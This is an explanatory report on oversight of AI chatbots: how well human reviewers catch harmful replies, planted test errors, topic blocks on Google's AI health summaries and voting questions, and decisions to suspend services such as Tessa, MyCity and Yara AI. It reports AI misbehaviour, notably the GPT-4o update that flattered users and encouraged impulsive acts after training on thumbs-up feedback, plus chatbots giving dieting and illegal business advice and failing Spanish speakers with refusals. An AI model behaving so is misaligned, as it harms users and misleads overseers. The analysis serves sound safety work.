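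The transcriptionists had an easier task than a chatbot reviewer. They were professionally trained for it, and they could compare the text with a recording of what the doctor said. A chatbot reviewer has no equivalent recording of the correct answer to a patient's question. Many of the transcription errors also made no sense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", or "layman will try therapy" for treatment with the drug lamotrigine, whereas a language model's errors usually appear in sentences that make sense.

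Reviewers could miss dictation errors that looked plausible. In one note, the doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Anyone following the signed note would therefore have given the opioid every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain. A chatbot might make the same kind of omission.

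Live use of drafted replies also offers some reassurance. Hu and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 replies to patients. In the published examples, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. Good reviewers should do this, but we can't tell from examples how often the physicians did.

### How many harmful replies reach users

The residual rate, the share of bad replies that still reach users, equals 1 − *fr*, where *f* is the filter's catch rate and *r* is the reviewers' catch rate. In the worked example, the filter flags 450 of the day's 500 harmful replies, and the other 50 reach users whatever the reviewers do.

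If reviewers stop 70 percent of the 450 flagged harmful replies, they stop 315 and miss 135. Adding the 50 that were never flagged, 185 harmful replies reach users each day, a residual rate of 37 percent. If reviewers stop only 30 percent, 365 reach users, or 73 percent. If they stop about one-third, as in the Biro experiment, about 350 do. In all three cases, the operator could truthfully report that its filter catches 90 percent of harmful replies and that a person reads every reply it flags.

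The calculation also shows where extra money would help most. The table compares the original filter with the two more expensive options from the worked example: a lower threshold that flags 98 percent of harmful replies, and having people read every reply.

| What people read | Reviewers on shift | Harmful replies that reach users, if reviewers stop 30% | If they stop 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged by the original filter | 31 | 365 | 185 |
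| Replies flagged at the lower threshold | 114 | 353 | 157 |
| Everything | 556 | 350 | 150 |

If reviewers stop 30 percent of the harmful replies they read, hiring 525 more people to read everything would save only 15 more users a day from a harmful reply. That estimate is optimistic, because harmful replies would be much rarer among those each reviewer read. Raising the catch rate from 30 to 70 percent would stop 180 more harmful replies a day with the same 31 people. If this doubled the time spent on each reply, the service would need 61 reviewers, which is still far cheaper than lowering the threshold. Nobody has shown that doubling the time would raise the catch rate this much, but an operator should test it before hiring hundreds of people to review at the current rate.

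### Measuring the catch rate while the service runs

Airports already test their baggage screeners on the job. Many countries require a system that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately shows them that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

A chatbot operator can do the same by placing known bad replies in the review queue. If reviewers stop 60 of 100 planted replies, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 50 to 70 percent. With 31 reviewers on shift, planting one reply per person per day tests the team on more than 100 replies in four days and adds less than 1 percent to the workload. Testing a single reviewer on 100 replies at that rate takes about five months.

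The planted replies have to look like the chatbot's real mistakes. The best source is probably the bad replies that experts have already found in random samples, with the details changed so that reviewers don't recognise them. The operator can make realistic omissions by deleting one essential sentence, such as the advice to go to hospital, from a good reply. The test should also include replies that experts have passed, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The software must prevent planted replies from reaching users, even when a reviewer approves them.

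Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To measure how many of the chatbot's real mistakes get through, the operator can have experts review a random sample of approved replies without telling them what the first reviewer decided. In the worked example, if reviewers stop 70 percent of the harmful replies and reject no good ones, about 26 of every 1,000 approved replies are harmful. If they stop only 30 percent, about 60 are. A sample of 1,000 replies is enough to tell these two cases apart.

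Experts miss errors too. Zhou and colleagues had two people independently mark errors in 33 notes. Both had every opportunity to be careful, yet each missed about 22 percent of the errors that the other found. Most of these were minor, but one in five concerned clinical information. Experts can also disagree about which answers are wrong, as Google's clinicians and outside experts have about the company's health summaries.

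The number of bad replies that two reviewers both miss can be estimated from how much their rejections overlap. Suppose two people independently read the same 1,000 flagged replies and each rejects 40, with 20 replies rejected by both. If all the rejections are right, the second reviewer found half of the bad replies the first one found, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all bad replies. Since that reviewer rejected 40, there are probably about 80 in total. The two reviewers found 60 between them, so about 20 got past both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

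The estimate depends on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently. If both tend to overlook the same omissions, the true number of missed replies is higher than 20. If some of their rejections only reflect personal taste, the overlap is smaller than it should be and the estimate comes out too high.

Agreement statistics are easier to report but can be very misleading. In this example, both reviewers reject 20 replies and both approve 940, so they agree on 96 percent, even though each misses half of the bad replies. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Two people who each rejected a random 4 percent would agree on about 92.3 percent of the replies. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (96 − 92.3) ÷ (100 − 92.3), or about 0.48. This is much less misleading than 96 percent, but it still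 measures agreement rather than accuracy, so two reviewers who miss the same errors can have a kappa of 1.

Approval times are easy to collect, since review software can record when someone opens and approves a reply. Hospitals already keep such logs, and *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used them to study how staff handled drafts. If someone approves a 200-word medical answer after four seconds, they can't have read it properly. A gradual fall in approval times over several months is also worth investigating, although reviewers may have become familiar with common questions. A long approval time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

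### Remedies that researchers have tested

Planted errors may improve reviewers' work as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of the displays. When they added 50 displays that all contained a T and told participants afterwards where it was, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

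But the benefit depended on how similar the targets were. When participants searched for both Ts and Os, practice with one letter did little to help them find the other. This suggests that planting wrong doses in chatbot replies would make reviewers better at finding wrong doses, but possibly no better at noticing a missing warning. The measured catch rate for doses would then be higher than the rate for other errors. An operator can guard against this by regularly changing the kinds of error it plants.

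Other attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making searchers respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. The failure of forced delays suggests that greying out the "approve" button for 30 seconds wouldn't help much. It would prevent four-second approvals, but reviewers could spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else.

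Having a second person read every reply could stop more bad ones. Two independent reviewers who each stop 30 percent of bad replies would together stop 51 percent, and two who each stop 70 percent would stop 91 percent. However, a second reading doubles the cost, and studies of visual search disagree on whether it reduces the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. If the budget allows a second reading of only some replies, it should probably go to those where a missed error would be most dangerous.

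Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. Requiring reviewers to write a full reply before looking at the draft would also remove most of the time saved. A quicker version would first show the reviewer only the question and ask them to note how urgent it is and what a safe answer must mention. For the child with ketoacidosis, the note might read "emergency, check blood sugar", and the advice about stomach viruses would then look obviously wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on chatbot replies, but it is the remedy most directly aimed at omissions.

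Explanations of a machine's output can increase over-reliance on it, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If a draft reply states a drug's maximum dose, a link to the exact sentence that gives the dose probably helps the reviewer, while three paragraphs of plausible reasoning may only make a wrong draft more convincing.

A second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for the bias found among physicians in Pakistan. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements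 of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, and the method is cheap enough for any operator to try. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped, though the traffic light seems the more likely cause because it marked which recommendations physicians should doubt. The traffic light is in effect another automated filter, with its result shown to the reviewer. If all three models make the same mistake as the original model, the light turns green, and a reviewer who has learned to rely on it may look even less closely than before.

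### What the EU's AI Act asks for

European law now addresses automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. They must also be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

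These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment changed the schedule for the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. A chatbot that gives general information about debt or housing may fall into neither group, in which case Article 14 will not apply to it.

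The Act requires less than the evidence would justify, even for the systems it covers. Wrong AI advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives each reviewer 400 replies a day could remind them of automation bias every morning without giving them more time to check.

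Article 14 also doesn't require operators to measure their catch rate or meet a minimum one. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It doesn't require a second reader for a drafted chatbot reply, such as one about a child's symptoms.

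## Withholding answers to particular questions

If a chatbot keeps getting one kind of question wrong, its operator can stop it from answering those questions and leave the rest of the service running. This removes the risk that reviewers will miss a bad reply to a blocked question. A topic block can be as narrow as one exact sentence, which leaves most versions of the question open, or as broad as a whole field such as medicine, which also removes good answers.

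The operator also has to decide what users get in place of a withheld answer. It can show nothing or a fixed text written by experts, or refer people to an official website or a helpline. A milder measure is to keep generating answers but require a source for each one. New York chose blocking when it narrowed the range of questions its business chatbot would answer.

The best-documented case is Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini-generated summaries shown above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put the summaries' audience at 2.5 billion people a month. Nobody could read all the summaries before they appear, so blocking them for particular questions is one of the few ways to apply human judgement.

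### What Google removed

Google launched its AI search summaries widely in mid-May 2024, and users soon shared screenshots of absurd ones, including a tip to put glue on pizza. The Verge reported that Google was disabling summaries for individual searches by hand as the screenshots spread. By the end of the month the company had also made "more than a dozen technical improvements", according to Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. Removing summaries by hand was a reasonable response to viral screenshots, because curious people would copy the exact searches shown. It is less suited to health questions, because patients phrase them in their own words.

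In January 2026 The Guardian reported that several health summaries were misleading. The summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" listed many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report by British health organisations, had described the same fault in May 2025. According to the report, the summary was accurate only for adult men and relied on three American sources and one Indian one, although both countries' standards differ from Britain's. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reassuring range could lead them to skip a follow-up appointment.

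The other prominent example was a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK recommends the opposite for many patients, who need to keep their weight up to be fit for treatment.

By 11 January, Google had removed the summaries for the liver question above and for the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews...* (2026) confirmed two days later that neither search produced one. But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that Google had blocked only specific phrases. According to TechBriefly (2026), summaries initially still appeared when the Guardian searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the common abbreviation for a liver function test.

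Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged many of them "not inaccurate" and backed by good websites. Google declined to comment on individual removals, according to DRWF, a British diabetes charity.

The clinicians and the charities could both be right. A range copied correctly from an American laboratory's website is accurate for that laboratory but can mislead a woman in Leeds whose laboratory uses a different range. The charities asked what a patient would do after reading the numbers, which is the better question when deciding whether to withhold an answer. Google did not say how many examples its clinicians had found acceptable, so outsiders can't check their judgement.

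### Why blocking a wording fails

Google blocked two versions of the liver question. If people have four ways of opening it, five names for the test, four expressions for a normal result, and three ways of dealing with age and sex, including leaving them out, the question has 240 versions in total.

The table compares three possible rules. The first blocks the two exact phrases that Google blocked, the second blocks any question containing both "liver" and "range", and the third blocks everything about liver blood tests. Every question except the first and third is invented. ALT is an enzyme that liver blood tests measure, and the Spanish question asks for the normal values.

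| Question | Should the operator withhold the answer? | Exact phrases | Keywords | Whole topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what is the normal range for liver blood tests | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| liver enzyme range for a woman of 70 | Yes | Answered | Blocked | Blocked |
| lft reference range | Yes | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| is an ALT of 60 normal | Yes | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
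| valores normales de las pruebas hepáticas | Yes | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| do I need to fast before a liver blood test | No | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| what does ALT stand for | No | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| price range of a private liver scan | No | Answered | Blocked | Answered |

The exact phrases stop one of the five dangerous questions. The keywords stop two, but also block a harmless question about what a scan costs. The topic rule stops all five, but also withholds two harmless answers. This result assumes that the software recognises the topic perfectly, even in Spanish.

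A better rule would withhold any answer that gives a normal range for a liver test or interprets a result. It would block answers to the first five questions and allow answers to the last three. Keyword matching can't apply this rule, so the operator needs a model that judges what the person wants to know. That model is another automated filter, with its own catch rate and false-alarm rate.

Exact blocks work somewhat better in a search engine than in the table, because search engines suggest completions for a question, and many people accept them. If the two blocked phrases accounted for 60 percent of searches about normal liver results, blocking them would stop 60 percent of the bad summaries. Chatbot users get less help with their wording, often write several sentences, and ask follow-up questions. Someone who pastes in a page of results and then types "is that bad?" has used none of the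 words on a list, so the filter has to check the whole conversation.

The British Liver Trust (2026), the charity that had spotted the fault, welcomed Google's change but warned that a misleading summary might still appear "if the question is asked in a different way".

### What a topic block takes away

Google evidently continued to show summaries for health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent it 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Summaries appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions.

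For 2,065 of the questions with usable summaries, the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim that a good answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A model compared the summaries with these criteria and found such a claim in 22.2 percent, or about 458. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable summaries for questions that are too complex or risky, and call this "an easy step".

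Withholding answers is easy, but it removes useful answers along with harmful ones. Blocking all 2,065 summaries would remove about 1,607 that did not contain the harmful claim. Many of those were incomplete, but some would have helped. The loss is clearest for 413 questions that tested whether the summary sent people to care with the right urgency, which it did 94.9 percent of the time. Blocking answers to those questions would stop about 21 bad summaries and remove 392 sound ones, some of which told people to go to hospital at once.

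Google does seem to hold back on politically sensitive topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. Summaries appeared markedly less often on these topics. Overall, they appeared for 64.7 percent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the others. Google says it limits summaries on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics" but doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing summary reflects a deliberate block, low confidence in the answer, or a judgment that the search didn't need one.

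### Whether a source requirement is enough

Requiring sources instead of withholding answers lets users keep their answers and check them, but the sources often don't support what the chatbot says. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, the cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7 percent of the statements that cited them. Summaries with sources scored 39.2 percent for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 40.4 percent for summaries without them. This may be because the model composes an answer first and then finds pages to go with it.

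Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11 percent, but they used everyday trending searches and a different automated checker, so the two results are hard to compare. Either way, a source requirement would not have stopped the liver summary, which had four sources. To stop it, an operator would have had to require a British source that covered the patient's age and sex.

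Access to a trusted source doesn't ensure that a model uses it either. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from other websites that the chatbots cited, some of which seemed to be AI-generated.

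The stricter version lets the model answer only from a curated collection, as the eye hospital in Bangalore did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would prefer this for elections. Restricting the model this way reduces errors, but somebody has to keep the collection up to date, and the bot will answer "I don't know" more often.

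### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Questions about how to vote are a good test of topic blocks because the correct answers are public and change often. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines and postal voting rules differ between states and sometimes between counties. A voter who is given the wrong year's deadline may lose the chance to vote.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and three of Google's. Its researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going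 on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) included the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web.

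Whoever is right about Claude, Anthropic's explanation points to a weakness of topic blocks. A rule built into an app doesn't protect people who reach the same model through another company's product. Google would likewise have to apply a block separately to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot, unless the three share safeguards.

In 2024, Google blocked its Gemini chatbot from answering some voting questions. Gemini instead replied, "I'm still learning to answer this question" and sent people to Google Search, according to NBC News' *AI chatbots got questions about the 2024 election wrong*. This prevents Gemini from inventing an election deadline. But search pages can now also begin with an AI-generated summary, so it is safer to send people directly to their state's election website. In an August 2026 test, States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI pointed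 voters to those websites less than half the time.

Missing answers may also affect some groups more than others. In Gardner's results, 32 percent of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Some of these failures were probably technical rather than a result of policy, but they left users without an answer either way. Of the official sources cited in Spanish answers, only 15 percent were pages in Spanish.

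### Why outsiders found the faults first

The British Liver Trust noticed the liver problem in early 2025. In March, 70 health organisations met to discuss such errors, and in a May report they asked Google to suspend health summaries in Britain until it had fixed the errors. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) described misleading dental advice in another summary that November. Google removed the two liver summaries in January 2026, about eight months after the report but less than two weeks after The Guardian's first article.

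A company can quietly fix the mistakes it finds, so the public mostly hears about those found by outsiders. This case therefore doesn't prove that Google's own checks find little. But the question was an obvious one to test, and Google's reviewers either missed the fault for about a year or saw the answer and considered it acceptable. The clinicians' statement makes the second explanation quite plausible. If it is correct, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because they would have applied the same standard.

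The charities hear from patients who have just read their test results and are confused, an advantage that is hard to reproduce inside a technology company. Even so, they found some errors by luck, as when the MS Society saw a summary that described two separate diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as successive stages. It corrected the summary by publishing a web page that answered the question directly, but a charity can hardly do that for every possible mistake.

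Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from such answers leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it. The second point is slightly overstated, since OpenAI has a form for users in the EU, though campaigners who tested it got almost no responses. An operator that wants to learn about faults sooner could give specialist charities a named contact and a deadline for replies. This would cost far less than a team of reviewers.

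Outside tests also go out of date as models and rules change, which is one reason Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, want continuous monitoring. Outsiders can test only the questions they think to ask, and they can't see what a chatbot tells someone in a long private conversation about their own illness.

### How wide to make the block

Let *p* be the share of answers in a class that would do harm. Let *H* be how much worse a harmful answer is than what the operator would show instead, and *V* how much better a good answer is than that replacement. Withholding the whole class is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*, or equivalently if *H* ÷ *V* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

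| Class of answers | Harmful share | How many times larger than *V* must *H* be? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's health summaries, where physicians named a harmful claim | 22.2% | 3.5 |
| Voting logistics, average of seven services | 5.9% | 16 |
| Google's health summaries, on how urgently to seek care | 5.1% | 19 |

The last two classes have nearly the same share of harmful answers but call for different decisions. For a registration deadline, a link to the state's website is almost as good as a correct answer, so *V* is small, while a wrong date can keep someone from voting. The operator should probably replace the answer with the link. For chest pain, a good answer may save a life and a blank reply gives no help, so *V* is about as large as *H*. The operator should keep answering, or replace the answer with a text that lists the warning signs and gives the emergency number.

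What replaces a blocked answer therefore matters as much as the block, because removing a summary helps only if what remains is better. When Google removed the liver summaries, people saw short excerpts from ordinary search results instead. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared summaries with such excerpts for 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found that the two were inconsistent in 33 percent of them. Velez made a similar point about elections when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours researching at a county office.

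The operator should also split a class of questions when some parts of it have a larger share of harmful answers than others. If nearly all the errors about liver tests concern normal ranges, blocking questions about fasting withholds useful answers and prevents almost no errors. If the errors are scattered and nobody can describe what they have in common, only a wide block will work.

### Testing a block before relying on it

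A block needs two sets of test questions. One contains rewordings of the dangerous question, including abbreviations, misspellings, other languages and follow-ups that make sense only in context, and shows how many of these still get an answer. The other contains neighbouring questions that the chatbot answers well, and shows how many good answers the block removes. The people who write the rule shouldn't see either set, or they will fit the rule to it. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, also track the share of questions that get an answer, but a high share is reassuring only if few dangerous questions still get one.

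If none of 300 rewordings gets an answer, the true leak rate is probably below 1 percent, provided the rewordings resemble what people really type. The service's own logs are the best source of realistic rewordings. People who get no answer often ask again in other words, so the messages that follow a blocked question show how users get around the rule without meaning to.

Before turning the block on, the operator can test it for a day by recording which answers it would have withheld while users still receive them. Specialists can then read a few hundred of those answers. They should look for particular dangerous claims, such as a normal range with no mention of age or sex, because a general check for errors misses too much. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 28 percent of the summaries that passed a general check for factual errors still contained a harmful claim that physicians had named.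 If a day's delay could hurt someone, the operator should turn the block on first and run the same test on answers that the model generates but nobody receives.

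## Deciding when to suspend the whole service

A topic block works only if the operator can describe what the chatbot gets wrong. If nobody can, or if bad replies appear on every subject, the operator may have to suspend the service, taking all of it offline. Sometimes a rollback is enough, in which the operator replaces a faulty version of the model with the earlier one while the service keeps running. The four decisions below range from an American charity switching off its chatbot within a day of seeing the evidence to a city keeping one running for almost two years.

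### Tessa, switched off within a day

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years. In 2022, its six employees and about 200 volunteers dealt with nearly 70,000 people, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). In March 2023, the charity told volunteers that it was closing the helpline and would rely more on automated help, including a chatbot called Tessa.

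The researchers who built Tessa limited it to prewritten replies and tested that version. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a feature that generated new answers. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed. If Thompson is right, NEDA had no reason to have anyone check generated answers because it didn't know Tessa could produce them.

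In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for details, it recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. Maxwell posted about this, and by her account NEDA called her claim a lie on social media, then deleted its post once she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the fault. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA took Tessa down "until further notice".

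That is fast, but NEDA had received earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity. Tessa had told her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says that NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines in early 2023, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson doesn't know which incident Rauws means. If it happened, NEDA and Cass should have asked then how a chatbot that was supposed to have only prewritten replies had produced a new one.

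NEDA could in principle have asked Cass to turn off the new feature and return to the tested version. But Rauws says the snack advice came from the prewritten text, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, denies that her team wrote it. Because they disagree about what the tested version contained, it isn't clear that going back to it would have been safe.

### MyCity, kept open for 22 months

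New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On 29 March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances.

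Mayor Eric Adams announced the following Tuesday that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it. By then its page carried a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the bot answered yes when a journalist asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. In March 2025 the city widened the range again, adding material from 311, its general information service.

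The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) shows that little had improved by the end of that year. When auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the bot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It couldn't find a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" but could for a "5 year old kid", which makes the bot harder to use for people still learning English.

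People asked the bot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of its answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors put negative feedback at 71 percent of ratings, while the city's technology office put it at around 2.25 percent of all responses. Neither figure measures how often the bot was wrong, because annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating, and a shopkeeper wrongly told that refusing cash is legal may be happy with the answer.

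The office also claimed more than 95 percent accuracy. The auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked and got 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025. The office told them it had no plans to move the bot out of beta testing.

The city eventually closed the chatbot to save money. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and in January 2026 named the chatbot as a possible saving. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, about 0.004 percent of the gap. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after reading the news reports. The chatbot was offline by 4 February, 22 months after the first report.

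New York could have had people check every answer instead. The bot received more than 2,200 questions in two months, or about 36 a day. At two minutes each, checking the answers would have taken a little over an hour a day. One employee is unlikely to know the rules on wages, housing and waste, so the city would have needed several people for a few minutes each. This would have been awkward to organise but would have cost little compared with the bot.

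### The GPT-4o update, rolled back within a week

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model agreed with people far too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrate hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

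The fault came from a stage of training in which the model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

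Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The users' approval was very weak evidence of quality here. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that responses look better without being better. People asked which version they like will then favour the faulty one. Only the experts were judging something other than which version they liked.

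After the release, OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

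Reviewers reading individual replies would have struggled to spot this fault. A reply that praises someone's business plan may be justified, and the problem becomes clear only when the model praises every plan. A topic block would not have helped either.

### Yara AI, closed without an incident

Yara AI was a small start-up that offered emotional support through a chatbot. Its founders, the technology executive Joe Braidwood and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott, closed it in November 2025 and cancelled a planned subscription service. Braidwood said that nothing alarming had ever happened on Yara, but that the concern was what would happen when someone in crisis used it (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*).

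The company had given the model strict instructions, filtered users' messages and used other software to supervise conversations. It later added two modes, one for emotional support and one for getting people to outside help as fast as possible. Choosing between them required the software to detect who was in crisis, and Braidwood came to believe that no clear line separates everyday stress from something worse. People don't always know how bad their state is, and it can change during a conversation. Braidwood also thought that language models were poor at detecting small signs that build up over time.

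Braidwood's fears grew with news from elsewhere, including a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The decision to suspend the service finally came after OpenAI said that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to its chatbot.

Yara had also run out of money in July, and an Illinois law passed in August banned AI for therapy, which made investors harder to find. Braidwood has since started a company concerned with transparency in AI safety, so a story about the dangers of AI suits the new business. But Braidwood also says an investment fund was interested and that these same worries made pitching to it feel wrong, which suggests the worries were real.

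Yara had only a few thousand users, but keeping one clinician on duty around the clock to watch their conversations would have taken at least 4.2 full-time employees on 40-hour weeks. At $120,000 a year each, they would have cost about $500,000 annually, more than half of all the money the company ever had.

### The four decisions side by side

| | Tessa | MyCity | GPT-4o update | Yara AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
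| Trigger | Screenshots of weight-loss advice | A budget gap, after press reports of illegal advice | Early use, including users' feedback | News of harm on other chatbots |
| Earlier or interim measures | Fixes to single answers | Disclaimers, narrower scope | New system prompt | Filters, automated supervision, two modes |
| Who decided | The charity | A new mayor | The developer | The founders |
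| Delay | Under a day from the screenshots, about seven months from the first known complaint | About 22 months from the first report | About a day from OpenAI's conclusion to the start of the rollback | Months of growing worry, with no incident to count from |
| Stated reason | Possibly harmful information | Cost, and a bot that didn't work | Excessive agreement with users | Danger to people in crisis |

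None of the published accounts credits a reviewer of replies with triggering the decision to suspend a service. Outsiders often prompted it; for example, tests by a consumer group led the maker of Kumma, an AI teddy bear, to suspend sales. Koko's founder withdrew its bot because the messages felt sterile.

### When suspension makes sense

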